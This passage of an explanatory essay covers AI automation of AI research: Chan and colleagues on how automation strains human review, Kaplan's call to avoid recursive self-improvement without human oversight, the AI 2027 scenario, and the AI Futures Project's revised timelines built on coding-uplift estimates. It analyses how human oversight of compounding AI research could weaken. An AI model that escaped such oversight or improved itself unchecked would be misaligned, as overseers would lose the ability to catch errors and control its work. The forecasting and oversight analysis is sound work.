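Chan and colleagues describe how automation could both help and hinder review. People who no longer write code or run experiments have more time to check results, and AI can help them do it. But automated researchers produce more to check, and people who aren't involved in the details may lose the knowledge they need to notice errors. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record how researchers spend their time and how often errors get past reviewers, because little such data exists.

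Companies may also keep people involved on purpose. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". If Anthropic keeps to this, the time people need to understand and approve each step will limit how fast its gains can compound, even if Claude could take those steps alone.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known forecast of compounding gains is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with three co-authors in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research. In early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. The multiplier reaches 2x by the end of the year, 3x in January 2027 and 4x in March. By September 2027, it is about 50x, and OpenBrain makes a year's algorithmic progress every week.

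Most of that growth comes in the last six months, after AI has matched the best human programmers. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* identifies a key assumption behind it, which is that strong coding agents will mature into research agents that understand experiments better. So even if events up to the end of 2026 had followed the scenario exactly, they would provide little evidence about whether the jump from 4x to 50x is realistic.

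The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has since moved its dates in both directions. In December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, then found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028.

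By August the group was relying mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In the simplest version of its method, the gain above 1x doubles at regular intervals until AI can replace all of a company's programmers:

months = doubling time × log2((final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

The table shows Kokotajlo's values for August, followed by the two figures from METR that the group used in November.

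| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present coding uplift | 2x | Judged from METR's trials, a poll of Anthropic's staff and a private estimate |
| Doubling time of the gain above 1x | 5 months | Judged; staff surveys suggest about 3.5 months |
| Uplift when AI can replace all programmers | 20x | Judged; the group's full model gives 32x |
| Speed of Anthropic's progress compared with the past | about 2x | Estimated from test scores and unpublished evidence |
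| Share of the acceleration due to AI | about 80% | METR's guess |

With Kokotajlo's values, AI can replace programmers after 21 months, in about May 2028. Starting from 1.04x, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the date is spring 2030. If Anthropic's staff were right about their 4x, it is autumn 2027. The date therefore varies by two and a half years depending on the starting multiplier, which nobody has measured well.

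In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's figures, that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7x, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. All of them now think that, unless companies deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

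They used several methods, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. The February 2027 date comes from only the runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution. The mid-2028 date comes from extrapolating what staff say about their own uplift, and another method uses Anthropic's data on how much of its research it has automated. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, the 1.7x would fall below 1.5x, and the case for 2027 would be weaker.

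In December 2025, the group moved its forecast later, largely because it expected smaller early speed-ups. It moved the forecast earlier in November 2026, mainly because METR's report implied larger ones. The group admits it hasn't worked out why its model was wrong. Its new dates could be right, but they rely heavily on METR's guess about AI's contribution.

Davidson draws a more cautious conclusion from the same report: he thinks an intelligence explosion "could still go either way". He considers the report strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, and moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. His view has changed most on how much extra research labour each improvement in AI provides, and only slightly on whether that labour can overcome a shortage of computing power.
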